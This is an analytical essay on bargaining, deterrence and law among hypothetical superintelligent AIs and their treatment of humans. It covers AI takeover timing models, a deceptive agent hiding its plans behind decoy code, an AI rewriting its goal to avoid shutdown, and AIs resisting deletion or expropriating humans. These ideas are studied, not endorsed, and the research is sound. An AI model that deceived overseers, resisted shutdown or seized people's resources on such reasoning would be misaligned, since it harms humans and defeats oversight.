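In these experiments, the software always runs the programs or applies the strategies that the players can see. Nothing guarantees this between A and B, so A could show B a peaceful program and run another one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can switch to programs that act differently but look the same, the game has only the equilibrium outcomes it had without transparency, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means that both seize.

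They also simulated programs that receive an imperfect signal of their opponent's identity. The programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent with which they would cooperate. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under complete transparency. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but cooperation at high transparency does not.

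Even genuine code can mislead an agent that reads it. In one of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move, hide the prediction under harmless-sounding names and include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule.

One reply is that B need not understand everything about A if it can demand a proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so B might be able to check a proof from a much cleverer A. In work by Duclaux and colleagues, language models wrote most of about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, which a separate program then checked. But a proof about a program doesn't show that A's machines run it, or that A has no other copies elsewhere. A and B would also need to inspect hardware, or run both programs on a machine they had built together.

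### Revealing only what a bargain needs

Openness can also be dangerous. In an earlier example, A demanded 0.9 of a planet and accepted a 30% risk of war because it couldn't tell whether B was tough or weak. If B is tough but relies on a secret weapon that A could disable if it knew about it, B can't safely prove its strength.

Clifton discusses a solution from his 2022 paper with DiGiovanni. An agent reveals its secrets only if the other first commits to a particular agreement. For example, A might promise to ask a tough B for 0.65 and a weak B for 0.9, and not to use anything else it learns. Copies of both agents could then inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would release only the resulting division and erase the copies. A would get 0.825 on average, compared with 0.78 from its risky demand. A tough B would get 0.35, compared with 0.3 from war. A weak B could refuse the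 inspection, but A would take this as a sign of weakness and demand 0.9 anyway.

According to Clifton, agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available. The practical difficulty is preventing A's copy from passing on what it learns. If the copy could tell A where the weapon is, B would be worse off than if B had said nothing.

### Merging goals

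A and B could also replace themselves with a single agent in a goal merger. Clifton uses the term "value handshake" for building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Neither agent would willingly accept a successor that served its goal worse than a war would, so each one's prospects in war limit the terms they can agree on.

Suppose the star system yields 100 units of energy per period. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the output. Under an armed truce, A holds 60 units and B holds 40, but each spends a third of its share on weapons. If A and B merged into a single successor, it would not need those weapons.

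| | Energy for pi | Energy for paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Armed truce | 40 | 27 |
| War, on average | 48 | 32 |
| Merger at 60 to 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both agents prefer the merger. The successor's goal needs careful wording, though. Suppose each unit of energy makes one digit or one paperclip, and the successor maximises 0.6 × digits + 0.4 × paperclips. A unit spent on pi then always adds more than a unit spent on paperclips, so the successor makes no paperclips at all. Weighting the logarithms of the two amounts fixes this. If x is the energy spent on pi, the successor maximises

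0.6 log x + 0.4 log(100 − x)

which is highest at x = 60.

A merger could also prevent the war in the two-period example. If A and B merged in the first period, and the successor gave 1.6 units to B's goal and 0.4 to A's, no separate A would exist in the second period to demand more.

An agent's goal might be impossible to separate from the rest of it. If A is a neural network, its goal may be spread across billions of numbers that also store its knowledge and skills. A and B might avoid having to separate their goals by training a successor on a weighted average of their judgements about outcomes. They could also write the treaty in terms of energy budgets, without fully describing either goal. Over time, agents with separable goals might outcompete the rest because they could merge more easily, but this selection wouldn't help if the first superintelligences were opaque and fought early.

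### Is the successor Hobbes's sovereign?

The successor closely resembles Hobbes's sovereign, since A and B make the agreement, the successor holds all the weapons but has promised nothing, and no judge stands above it. The main difference is that Hobbes's ruler keeps his own desires, whereas the successor's terminal goal is the treaty itself. If A and B build it correctly, it has no reason to break the treaty. Most of the danger Locke saw in an absolute ruler then lies in how A and B build the successor. If A hid a flaw that later made it devote everything to pi, B would have nobody to appeal to and might no longer exist.

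The agents also face Hobbes's problem of who disarms first, but they can reduce it by disarming in steps. If A has 60 units and B has 40, A could hand over 6 and B 4 in each of ten steps. If B kept its first 4 after A had handed over 6, A would still have 54 units to B's 40 and could stop there.

A complete merger would bring peace without the rule of law, because it would leave no separate parties for the law to bind. If the two agents stayed separate and built a third body only to enforce published rules on them both, the result would be closer to a government under law. Humans probably couldn't prove their intentions the way these agents could, so they might have no part in either agreement.

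*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker form of delegation. Six language models played four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, they proposed and voted on a mediator, a published plan that would move on behalf of anyone who delegated to it. On a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% with no help, 70% with mediators and 80% with binding contracts for payments between players. The results show that models will often use such devices when they exist, but the experiment's software guaranteed that the mediators and contracts worked as described. A and B would have to build them without that guarantee.

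### Changing one's own goal, and the race to do it first

An agent might change its goal without merging with another. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a hypothetical paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The programmers wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what they want. It expects this change to lead to more paperclips.

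Miller and colleagues argue that behaving kindly while keeping its old goal may not be enough for the agent, because others may treat it better only if they can see that its goal has changed. They expect such changes mainly when the agent cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goal. An agent far stronger than all others has no need to change its goal. Fierce competition, by contrast, might push many agents towards nearly the same goal, with only a small weight left on what each first wanted. A and B would then have less to disagree about, but they could still compete for the energy they need to survive.

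The same method can make threats believable. Miller and colleagues quote Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its goal and revealing it. In the earlier case of incompatible demands, A and B fought over the planet because A had bound itself to accept no less than 0.65 and B no less than 0.45. If either had visibly bound itself first, the other would have done best to take what was left, which was 0.55 for A or 0.35 for B.

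In a commitment race, the first agent that visibly binds itself gets the better deal, so each has a reason to hurry, and perhaps to avoid looking at the other until it has finished. Being able to read each other's code prevents war only if the agents read before they bind themselves. Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats.

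One remedy he describes is to give an agent a surrogate goal, so that it takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to what it really values. A blackmailer can then make the harmless threat instead, and little of value is lost if the blackmailer carries it out.

Surrogate goals limit the damage from threats, but A and B would still prefer different bargains. In the merger example, A's goal could receive anything from 48 to 68 units, and both agents would still do at least as well as in a war. Clifton also mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about what is fair. In a simple version, B refuses an offer it considers unfair just often enough that A gains nothing by making it.

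For the disputed planet, suppose B thinks 0.6 is a fair share for A, but A demands 0.65. If B accepts 60% of the time and otherwise fights, A gets 0.59 on average, slightly less than if it had asked for 0.6. This removes A's incentive to be greedy, but if A sincerely believes that 0.65 is fair and won't ask for less, the two still go to war 40% of the time. Even if A asked for only 0.61, B would have to refuse slightly more than one time in eleven to remove that incentive.

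## Whether several powers could survive and enforce law together

A treaty or merger requires at least two agents that survive long enough to agree to it. If agent A becomes superintelligent first and disables agent B before B can defend itself, A has no equal left to make law with. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a question of timing.

### Whether the leader can strike in time

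In their simplest model, two AIs take equally long to develop, but B starts later than A. They call this delay the lag. Once developed, A needs some time to plan and carry out an attack, and B needs some time to plan and carry out a defence. The attack disables B permanently if B's defence isn't ready, and fails otherwise. So A ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

The time the AIs take to develop drops out, because it delays both of them equally.

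Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases. Their figures are averages without a unit, so take them as days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence | Chance that A ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | about 0.3% |

In the first case, A can strike 6 days after it has developed, but B isn't safe until day 63. In the second case, B is safe on day 18, 12 days before A is ready.

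These chances are extreme because the model assumes the true times are close to the averages, with standard deviations of one to three days. If the lag and the attack time in the second case each had a standard deviation of ten days, A's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 20%. Nobody can predict such times to within three days, so the inequality is more useful than the probabilities.

The inequality favours the leader, A, which wins however short B's lag is if attack and defence take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suspect that attacks on computer systems are quicker than defences when neither side has invested much. If B's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, B has a one in 100 chance of having fixed the flaw that A found. The advantage may pass to the defence once B can find nearly all the flaws. Superintelligences might well search that thoroughly,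 but the leader would have started its search earlier.

### Would the leader attack at once?

The simplest model has A attack as soon as it can, whatever it wants and whatever it believes about B. This is a very strong assumption, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax it in later versions. Let p be A's estimate of its chance of success, V the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of leaving B alone. A then attacks when

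pV + (1 − p)F > N

If victory is worth 100 to A (V), peace 60 (N) and a failed attack 20 (F), A attacks when its chance of success (p) is above 50%. If B could retaliate so harshly that F fell to −100, p would have to be above 80%. If a failed attack were no worse than peace, A would attack with any chance of success.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty, because they assume victory is worth far more than peace. That assumption fits an agent that can always use more energy. But an agent that could do nearly everything it wanted with half the star system might value peace at 95, and would then attack only if it was about 94% sure of winning.

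The leader may also not know that it is ahead. An agent that prepares an attack while a rival is secretly ahead has no defence ready when the rival strikes, so doubt about who is ahead makes defending more attractive. Having more rivals also makes defending more attractive. Suppose A has an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival and gains only if it defeats them all. With the first set of values above, it would attack three rivals, with a 51% chance of success, but not four, with a 41% chance. But the chances might not be independent. For example, if all the rivals ran on the same kind of chip, one flaw could disable them all.

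No version of the model includes bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission by pointing to the commitment problem, since A would still gain by attacking after B had made concessions. This defence is good if the agents can't bind themselves, but much weaker if they can inspect each other or merge.

Omitting bargaining also affects what would help keep the peace. Agents that know little about each other are safer when they can't bargain, because none can be sure that its attack would work, but when they can bargain, the same ignorance makes it harder to find a deal that both sides prefer to war.

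### One winner or many

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a modest lead could be decisive if progress speeds up. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover point", where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover point.

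Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of this curve makes no difference in their model. This is only because the model ignores how strong the two sides are when they fight, and they accept that the result would change if A's chance of winning depended on relative capability. Suppose that chance follows the contest success function with m = 1. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes A 1.4 times as capable as B, and it wins 59% of the time. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes A 64 times as capable, and it wins 98% of the time.

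Hanson expects many similarly capable AIs. In a debate with Yudkowsky, he has argued that AI will improve through many small innovations, which firms will sell to and copy from one another, so that no project gets far enough ahead to take over. In the timing model, this would mean short lags and many rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect the lag to be shorter when there are many competitors, and longer when capability jumps suddenly.

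Tyler, in *The Second Superintelligence*, expects the first superintelligence to spread so quickly that no competitor can establish itself. He thinks its methods would be hard to copy because they would be trade secrets kept on private servers. He answers the objection that the world's companies haven't merged into one by saying that competition law holds them back and might fail against a superintelligence. The comparison with companies is weak support for Hanson's side anyway, because the regulators who keep companies apart belong to a state. If two superintelligences arose at once, Tyler thinks they would probably have incompatible goals and fight until one prevailed.

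Much of this disagreement is about whether discoveries would spread faster than a leader could exploit them. The answer might depend on the kind of discovery, since a rival can copy a published method in days but may need years to build a factory.

### A promise to side with the victim

Several agents might survive and still have no law. If none of them is stronger than the rest combined, the strongest coalition can take what it likes from everyone else, until its members quarrel and another coalition forms. The agents could end this by promising in advance to side with the victim of any attack. An attacker stronger than its victim would then face nearly everyone else as well.

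An agent that breaks this promise alone will fail, because the others will punish it. A group can break the promise safely only if its members hold most of the power, and someone has to organise them. Any agent the organiser approaches may report the plot, and has a good reason to if the others also punish those who keep quiet.

Suppose there are 100 equally strong agents, so a plotter needs 50 recruits, and each agent it approaches has a 2% chance of reporting it. The plotter gets all 50 without being reported only 36% of the time, or 8% if each agent's chance of reporting is 5%. With three agents, the plotter needs just one recruit and avoids being reported 98% of the time at the lower reporting chance and 95% at the higher.

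Superintelligences might find plotting easier than people do. A plotter that could read other agents' code might approach only those that would agree. Agents that think alike might also reach the same decision at the same moment without sending messages.

### Why looters should fear the next looting

A successful looting gives everyone a reason to expect another. Suppose 100 agents each hold 100 units. Ninety of them loot the other ten, and the fighting destroys a fifth of what the victims held. The looters share the rest equally. Then they loot ten of their own, chosen at random, and so on.

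| Lootings so far | Average holding of the first 90 looters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 108.9 |
| 2 | 106.5 |
| 3 | 103.8 |
| 4 | 100.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 |

An agent that expects the looting to stop after one round gains about 9 units by joining in, but one that expects five rounds loses on average and has a 44% chance of ending with nothing. Some agents may be confident that nobody will ever pick them as a victim, but they would still have to recruit many others who lack that confidence.

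One clear dividing line weakens both protections. Suppose the first ten victims differ in design from the other ninety agents, who are very similar to one another. The ninety can reasonably expect the looting to stop there, and each to keep its 109 units, because no other line stands out. They also have less need for a secret plot, since each can guess which side the others will take. An agent should therefore feel safer in a population with many overlapping differences, and with trade between all the groups, than in one with two camps. Giving each camp its own legal system would make the line even clearer.

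The promise also fails if one agent outgrows the rest. Suppose ten agents start equal, nine of them grow by 10% per period, and the tenth, A, grows by 20%. After about 25 periods, A is stronger than the other nine combined. The nine would need a rule that limited growth or made A share its discoveries, and it would have to work before the shift in power gave them a reason to attack.

### Three agents

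With only three agents, any two can beat the third. Suppose A, B and C hold 100 units each. If A and B loot C, and a fifth of C's holdings is lost in the fighting, A and B hold 140 each. But neither now has a third agent to help it against the other. With the decisiveness parameter at 1, each spends half of its 140 units on weapons and keeps 70. If the three had instead lived under law, and each had spent 10 units on weapons to maintain it, each would have kept 90. B therefore keeps more by defending C than by helping A loot it.

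This depends on A and B being unable to trust each other afterwards. If they merge their goals, they need no weapons against each other, and each goal gets 140 units instead of 90. Methods that could prevent war between two superintelligences could therefore also help two of them rob a third, much like the cartel Cowen fears among protection agencies.

C could counter by proposing that it and B loot A instead, with B keeping 160 of the resulting 280 units and C keeping 120. A could then outbid C, and whichever agent is left out can always improve on the latest offer. The bidding stops when two of them bind themselves to a deal, so each has a reason to merge with another quickly, before the other two merge without it. A merger of all three would avoid the fight, but only if they completed it before any two merged.

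### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

A promise to side with the victim helps little if the agents can't agree on who the victim is. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law's main function is to settle this. In their model, a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, who have no police and can punish cheating only by refusing to trade. If one buyer refuses for one period, the penalty is too small to deter cheating, but it is large enough if both refuse.

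For example, suppose A sells to B and C and earns 3 units per period from each. Cheating one of them gains A 4 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing that customer for the next period costs A 2.7 units, so A cheats. If both customers stop buying for that period, A loses 5.4 units, which is more than it gains by cheating, so it doesn't cheat.

Buyers B and C each have a private view of what counts as cheating, and neither can see the other's, so they need a public body to rule on which acts are wrong. This could be a court, a council of elders or a single respected judge. The body cannot punish anyone itself, and works only because both buyers act on its rulings.

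Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011) explains formally why C would give up a period's trade with A because A had cheated B. By joining the boycott, C shows that it still finds the system worth supporting. If C keeps buying from A, A and B conclude that C has given up on the system, and A can cheat both B and C from then on.

C must also think the rulings good enough to justify joining a boycott. Suppose joining lowers C's payoff by 1.5 units, and A's cheating, if undeterred, would lower it by an average of 0.5 units per period. Let r be the share of this cheating that the court would also call wrong. Deterrence from the next period onwards is then worth 4.5r units to C, so C joins if r is at least a third. If C thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will join too, r must be at least two thirds.

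Hadfield and Weingast use this model to derive most of the features that philosophers list under the rule of law. The rulings must be public and clear, because each buyer has to know what the other will treat as wrong. They must be general and stable, so that each buyer can predict whether future rulings will protect it. The judge must be impartial and hear evidence from both sides, or the buyers can't rely on those predictions. Hadfield and Weingast add that a government able to enforce anything it liked would not need these features. If they are right, superintelligences that depended on one another for enforcement would have a practical reason to adopt the rule of law that an all-powerful sovereign would lack.

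The law only has to satisfy those whose help is needed for punishment. If B and C can deter A by themselves, the court can ignore a weaker buyer, D, without losing anything.

Hadfield and Weingast also list conditions in which no such law can last. The parties' views of right and wrong may be too far apart, the judge may be erratic or open to bribes, or the dealings may be too complex to classify consistently. People may also be unsure whether others follow the new rules or an older set. Superintelligences with very different designs might disagree too much about right and wrong, although they could write much more exact rules than people can. The model shows that law without a central enforcer can be stable once it exists, but does not explain how it would begin. Like grim trigger, it also assumes that the victim survives. If A could destroy B in one blow, C would need the power to punish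 A alone or with other allies.

### When subjects resist a ruler

The same reasoning applies to a ruler who is stronger than any one subject but weaker than all of them together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. Limits on a ruler last only if he gains by respecting them, which requires citizens to react together when he oversteps. Weingast notes that differences between citizens make this hard.

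One such difference arises when the ruler robs some subjects and pays others to stay out of it. Suppose A rules B and C, who have 100 units each per period and can overthrow A only by acting together. A starts taking 30 units per period from C and gives 15 of them to B. If B and C resist together, each loses 10 units in the first period and keeps its full 100 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's choices are worth:

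| What happens | Value to B |
|---|---|
| B resists together with C | 990 |
| B takes the payment, and A keeps paying | 1,150 |
| B takes the payment once, then A takes 30 per period from B too | 745 |

B should side with C unless it is more than 60% sure that A will keep paying. Human rulers often find it hard to make a promise of continued payment believable, which gives their subjects some protection. A superintelligence that could prove it would keep its promises might buy off B quite easily.

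Equal treatment makes joint resistance easier because it gives everyone whose help is needed a stake in the rules. *The logic of commitment* makes the related argument that people can commit themselves to upholding law under many different political and legal institutions when the law is equal. The chapter tests this reasoning in a computer simulation.

An agent seeking power may even want its supporters to be able to resist it. It needs allies to win, and they have reason to doubt that it will reward them afterwards. Its promise becomes more believable if it must answer to a council where its allies can compare how it has treated each of them and desert it together. This lets it recruit more allies. The council can constrain the agent only while the agent could not defeat all of the members at once.

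## Whether law among the strong would protect the weak

Even if A and B lived under a law that neither could safely break, that law might not cover the humans in their star system. A court like Hadfield and Weingast's can ignore anyone whose help it doesn't need, and humans could do little to help punish a superintelligence. Hanson thinks humans might still be safe if the superintelligences used the same law for everyone.

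### One law for robots and people

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that it matters more for robots to obey the law than to have the right values. He thinks his students, most of whom wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived, missed this point, as did two dozen experts at a workshop, who mostly agreed that the right values were the important thing. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be able and law-abiding, as we would want trading partners to be. Once they are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, like retirees. People's safety will then depend on whether robots respect property, and Hanson is hopeful that they will if they "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves". In a very rich universe, even a small income could buy humans a comfortable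 place, though not a central one.

Suppose a single register lists the planets owned by two superintelligent agents, A and B, and the land owned by humans. If A and B strike out the humans' entries, each may wonder whether its own will be next. Say the star system holds 100 units of property, and a breakdown of law between A and B would leave each 20 units worse off. If they split the humans' property equally, each can expect to gain only if half of that property is worth more than 20 units multiplied by the chance that seizing it causes a breakdown.

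| Units humans own | Chance of breakdown needed to protect them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 50 | Even certainty is not enough |

On these figures a slight doubt protects a small human holding, and nothing protects a very large one.

The philosopher David Chalmers had warned that a superintelligence merely neutral about human existence could be a disaster for us. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people with very different values, and that they depend much more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on empathy. He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

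Economic ties between humans and the strong agents could help, because overlapping differences protect agents from looting. If agent A owned shares in human farms and agent B rented computers from human towns, both would lose something by cancelling the humans' property rights.

### Dodos, hens and mice

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Humans never applied their property law to dodos, and until fairly recently often didn't apply it to people from other cultures. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. B might learn just as little about A from watching A seize a human town, in which case the chance of a breakdown would be close to zero.

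The supplement adds a technical reason. If A and B can inspect each other's minds, B can check directly whether A means to keep their agreements, so it doesn't need to judge A by how A treats humans. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design for a jointly built AI from one that would cheat them. So the methods that might prevent war between A and B would also remove one of their reasons to leave humans alone.

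The supplement then describes an imaginary city whose founders give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but before long they would surely hold almost all the power.

Unlike dodos and mice, humans can understand a contract and complain to a court. Human courts also protect the property of small children and people with dementia, who could not defend it themselves. But judges and voters were once children, may one day have dementia, and often love someone who has it. A superintelligence would have none of these reasons to protect humans. Being able to use the law is not enough either, since many peoples who signed treaties with stronger settlers lost their land anyway. The mouse city is a better argument against humans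 keeping most of the star system than against Hanson's modest retirement, which A and B might find too small to be worth any risk to seize.

### Adding AIs to an existing civilisation

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation concerned with future technologies, wants AIs to join humans' existing system of cooperation. Its chapter *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary deals that leave each party better off by its own standards. An agent that is one small player among many has an interest in keeping such a system going, because it can use the others' work for its own goals. The chapter also warns that trying to build one dominant AI could provoke rivals to attack first, even if the attempt would have failed.

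Orangutans are a difficult case for this view. Humans trade with one another while orangutans lose their forests to plantations. The landowner, the planter and the buyer of the palm oil may all have agreed freely, but nobody needed the orangutans' consent. An advocate of the Foresight plan could answer that humans, unlike orangutans, are already players, and that AIs would be joining under rules that humans wrote. This is a real advantage at the start, but it lasts only while AIs need something that humans can refuse. The argument about small players would also hardly apply to A and B, who would be enormous.

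The chapter's main precedent is the United States Constitution, which gave officials the power to check one another instead of relying on their goodness. Those checks restrained the powerful but did nothing for the nearly one in five Americans who were enslaved in 1790.

### Rights for AIs as protection for humans

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose protecting people by giving AIs legal rights. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, so such an AI has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to attack first. In their model each side can attack the other or ignore it. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

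| State of nature | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

A right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, and the two sides would in effect divide the 5,000 that a one-sided victory is worth. AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting back. Humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The right also burdens humans without benefiting them, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it later.

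Salib and Goldstein recommend contract rights instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would make either side pay damages if it broke the contract. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, and the gains would accumulate. If each trade brings each side 3, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. AIs would also need property rights, to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them, since otherwise people could threaten them instead of offering to trade.

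The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades are needed. With a discount factor δ per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. The threshold is easier to meet if trade is frequent. With a thousand trades a year, an agent need only value next year at about 55% of this one.

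A more serious weakness is that victory yields a fixed 5,000, while peace yields gains indefinitely. An AI that won a war would presumably keep using the planet afterwards. If it then gained 5 per round instead of 3, it would attack however patient it was. So the result depends on whether humans are worth more to the AI alive and trading than the resources they use up.

Salib and Goldstein think the weak could be protected, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better.

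This works only if the human worker doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. Suppose the AI's own robot needs one hour on a scarce chip and 2 units of energy to do a repair, while a human worker needs no chip but uses 5 units of energy, counting food and heating. An AI that is short of chips would hire the human, but one that is short of energy would send the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would also have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. A and B look like this second kind of AI, because they can always turn more energy into digits or paperclips.

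Even if trade is worth more than war, the two sides are in an assurance game, where mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will; if peace is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs rights early, when AIs are still too weak to attack and granting rights means a sacrifice for humans, to show that humans mean to cooperate.

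One objection is that AIs could spend their earnings on becoming strong enough to defeat humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that these AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, and that rights give them something to lose. The law could therefore also impose duties on them, such as forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight and requiring them to disclose how they use their computing power. Humans could also build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

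Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win a conflict with humans while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They also treat all AIs as a single player, so their model can't be used to tell whether one AI would care if another broke a contract with a human, which is the question that matters most for Hanson's proposal.

### Four reasons to take less than everything

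Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, starts with an agent, A, that gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc owned by humans to make paperclips. Thompson asks why A would not take the zinc, and weakens the humans' position step by step.

At first, humans can punish A for stealing zinc, for example by cutting off its electricity. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing A than by losing the zinc. Suppose they would lose 10 units from a theft. If they would lose only 6 by carrying out a punishment that recovers the zinc, A expects to be punished and buys the zinc instead, but if they would lose 15, A steals it.

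Next, A is too strong to punish, but B is equally strong and rules nearby. Each can rob the humans in its own territory, and neither can rob the other. If A takes everything, humans move to B's territory with much of their ability to produce. A can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. Write S for what A gets in the period when it takes everything, s for what it gets in each later period, and T for what it gets in each period by skimming. A prefers to skim when

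T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

As with grim trigger, multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) simplifies this to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what A loses next period by having robbed everyone, discounted by one period, and the right side is what A gains today. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the condition is 80δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 400 to A and robbery 280. At 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and robbery 120.

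In the third case, humans have nowhere to go, because A has no equal or because the superintelligences collude. The same condition applies, but s is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. If A is patient, it taxes them instead of taking everything, like Mancur Olson's stationary bandit, a robber who profits when the place he rules prospers. It might even cap its tax rate. If a promise to take no more than 30% led humans to produce 150 units instead of 100, A would collect 45 units, rather than the 40 it would get from a 40% tax on 100.

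Thompson's last case gives A only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Humans respond by producing only what they need to live on, and offer to make more if A pays first. A pays in advance if the discounted value of the trade is at least what it could get by ignoring humans. If the trade later yields 50 and ignoring humans yields 40, A pays when its discount factor is at least 0.8. The idea comes from research on African producers who traded on credit with bandits.

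Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if sanctions, flight and patience all fail at once. He expects an AI that can back itself up to be patient, so he thinks total theft unlikely. But avoiding total theft is a low standard, since Thompson himself says that slavery fits the model, with an owner who feeds and educates people because they then produce more. Slavery also undermines the last case, in which A can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but can't force them to work. If A could force them to work, it would have little reason to pay in advance.

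### When human work is worth little

In Thompson's model, A always gets more per period by skimming or taxing than it would after robbing everyone. If A could clear the humans' land and build its own mines there, its payoff in later periods, s, would depend on the machines. With S at 100 and T at 40, how patient A must be to protect humans changes as follows.

| A's later income after robbing everyone (s) | Lowest discount factor at which A holds back |
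|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 45 | None |

Once machines on the same land bring in more than 40 per period, A clears the land no matter how patient A is. A very patient agent would clear the land even at a loss in the first years if the machines earned more later.

Thompson argues that comparative advantage would keep human work valuable. A might do better to spend its time on interstellar engineering than on digging zinc, so it would leave the digging to people. But comparative advantage only means that there is some wage at which hiring people makes sense, and that wage may be less than they need to live on. Hanson makes the same point about horses, most of which could not have earned their keep once cars replaced them.

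Hanson's own plan avoids this problem because his humans are retirees who live on property instead of wages, so a fall in the value of human work would not directly harm them. But they depend on A and B respecting titles that humans can't defend. In Thompson's model, A respects no titles and leaves people alone only as long as they produce enough, so the same fall would remove A's reason to leave them anything.

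Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that already had everything it wanted from them.

### When the rivals fight, or agree too well

The flight model also assumes that A and B leave each other alone. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.8, so it would skim in peacetime. If there is a 10% chance each period that B will conquer A's territory, A's effective discount factor falls to 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so A takes everything at once. People who fled would also strengthen B, so in wartime A might prefer to destroy their mines or kill them.

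A peace in which A and B cooperated closely could be just as bad for humans. Both would gain from an agreement to send back anyone who fled, because each could then take more from the humans under its control. The United States Constitution similarly used to require states to return people who had escaped from slavery in another state. This law between powerful parties made the weak worse off by closing off their escape. Flight would therefore protect humans best if A and B were at peace but still competed for them.

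### Law that humans began

A and B might not have to invent their law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take several roles in existing human legal systems. He describes a start-up whose founder hands most of the work to AI agents. An agent that collects data from websites may break the sites' terms of use, so in practice the law applies to it. Another may buy data under a contract and want to sue if the seller doesn't deliver. AI agents currently have no standing in court, but they could hire people to act for them, and several websites already offer this service.

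Humans would perhaps have the best starting point if A and B had grown up using human contracts and courts. Existing property titles would then be an obvious place for A and B to draw boundaries, like the stream between Friedman's two farms. Humans would already hold many of those titles, and A and B would have to reopen a settled list to take humans off it.

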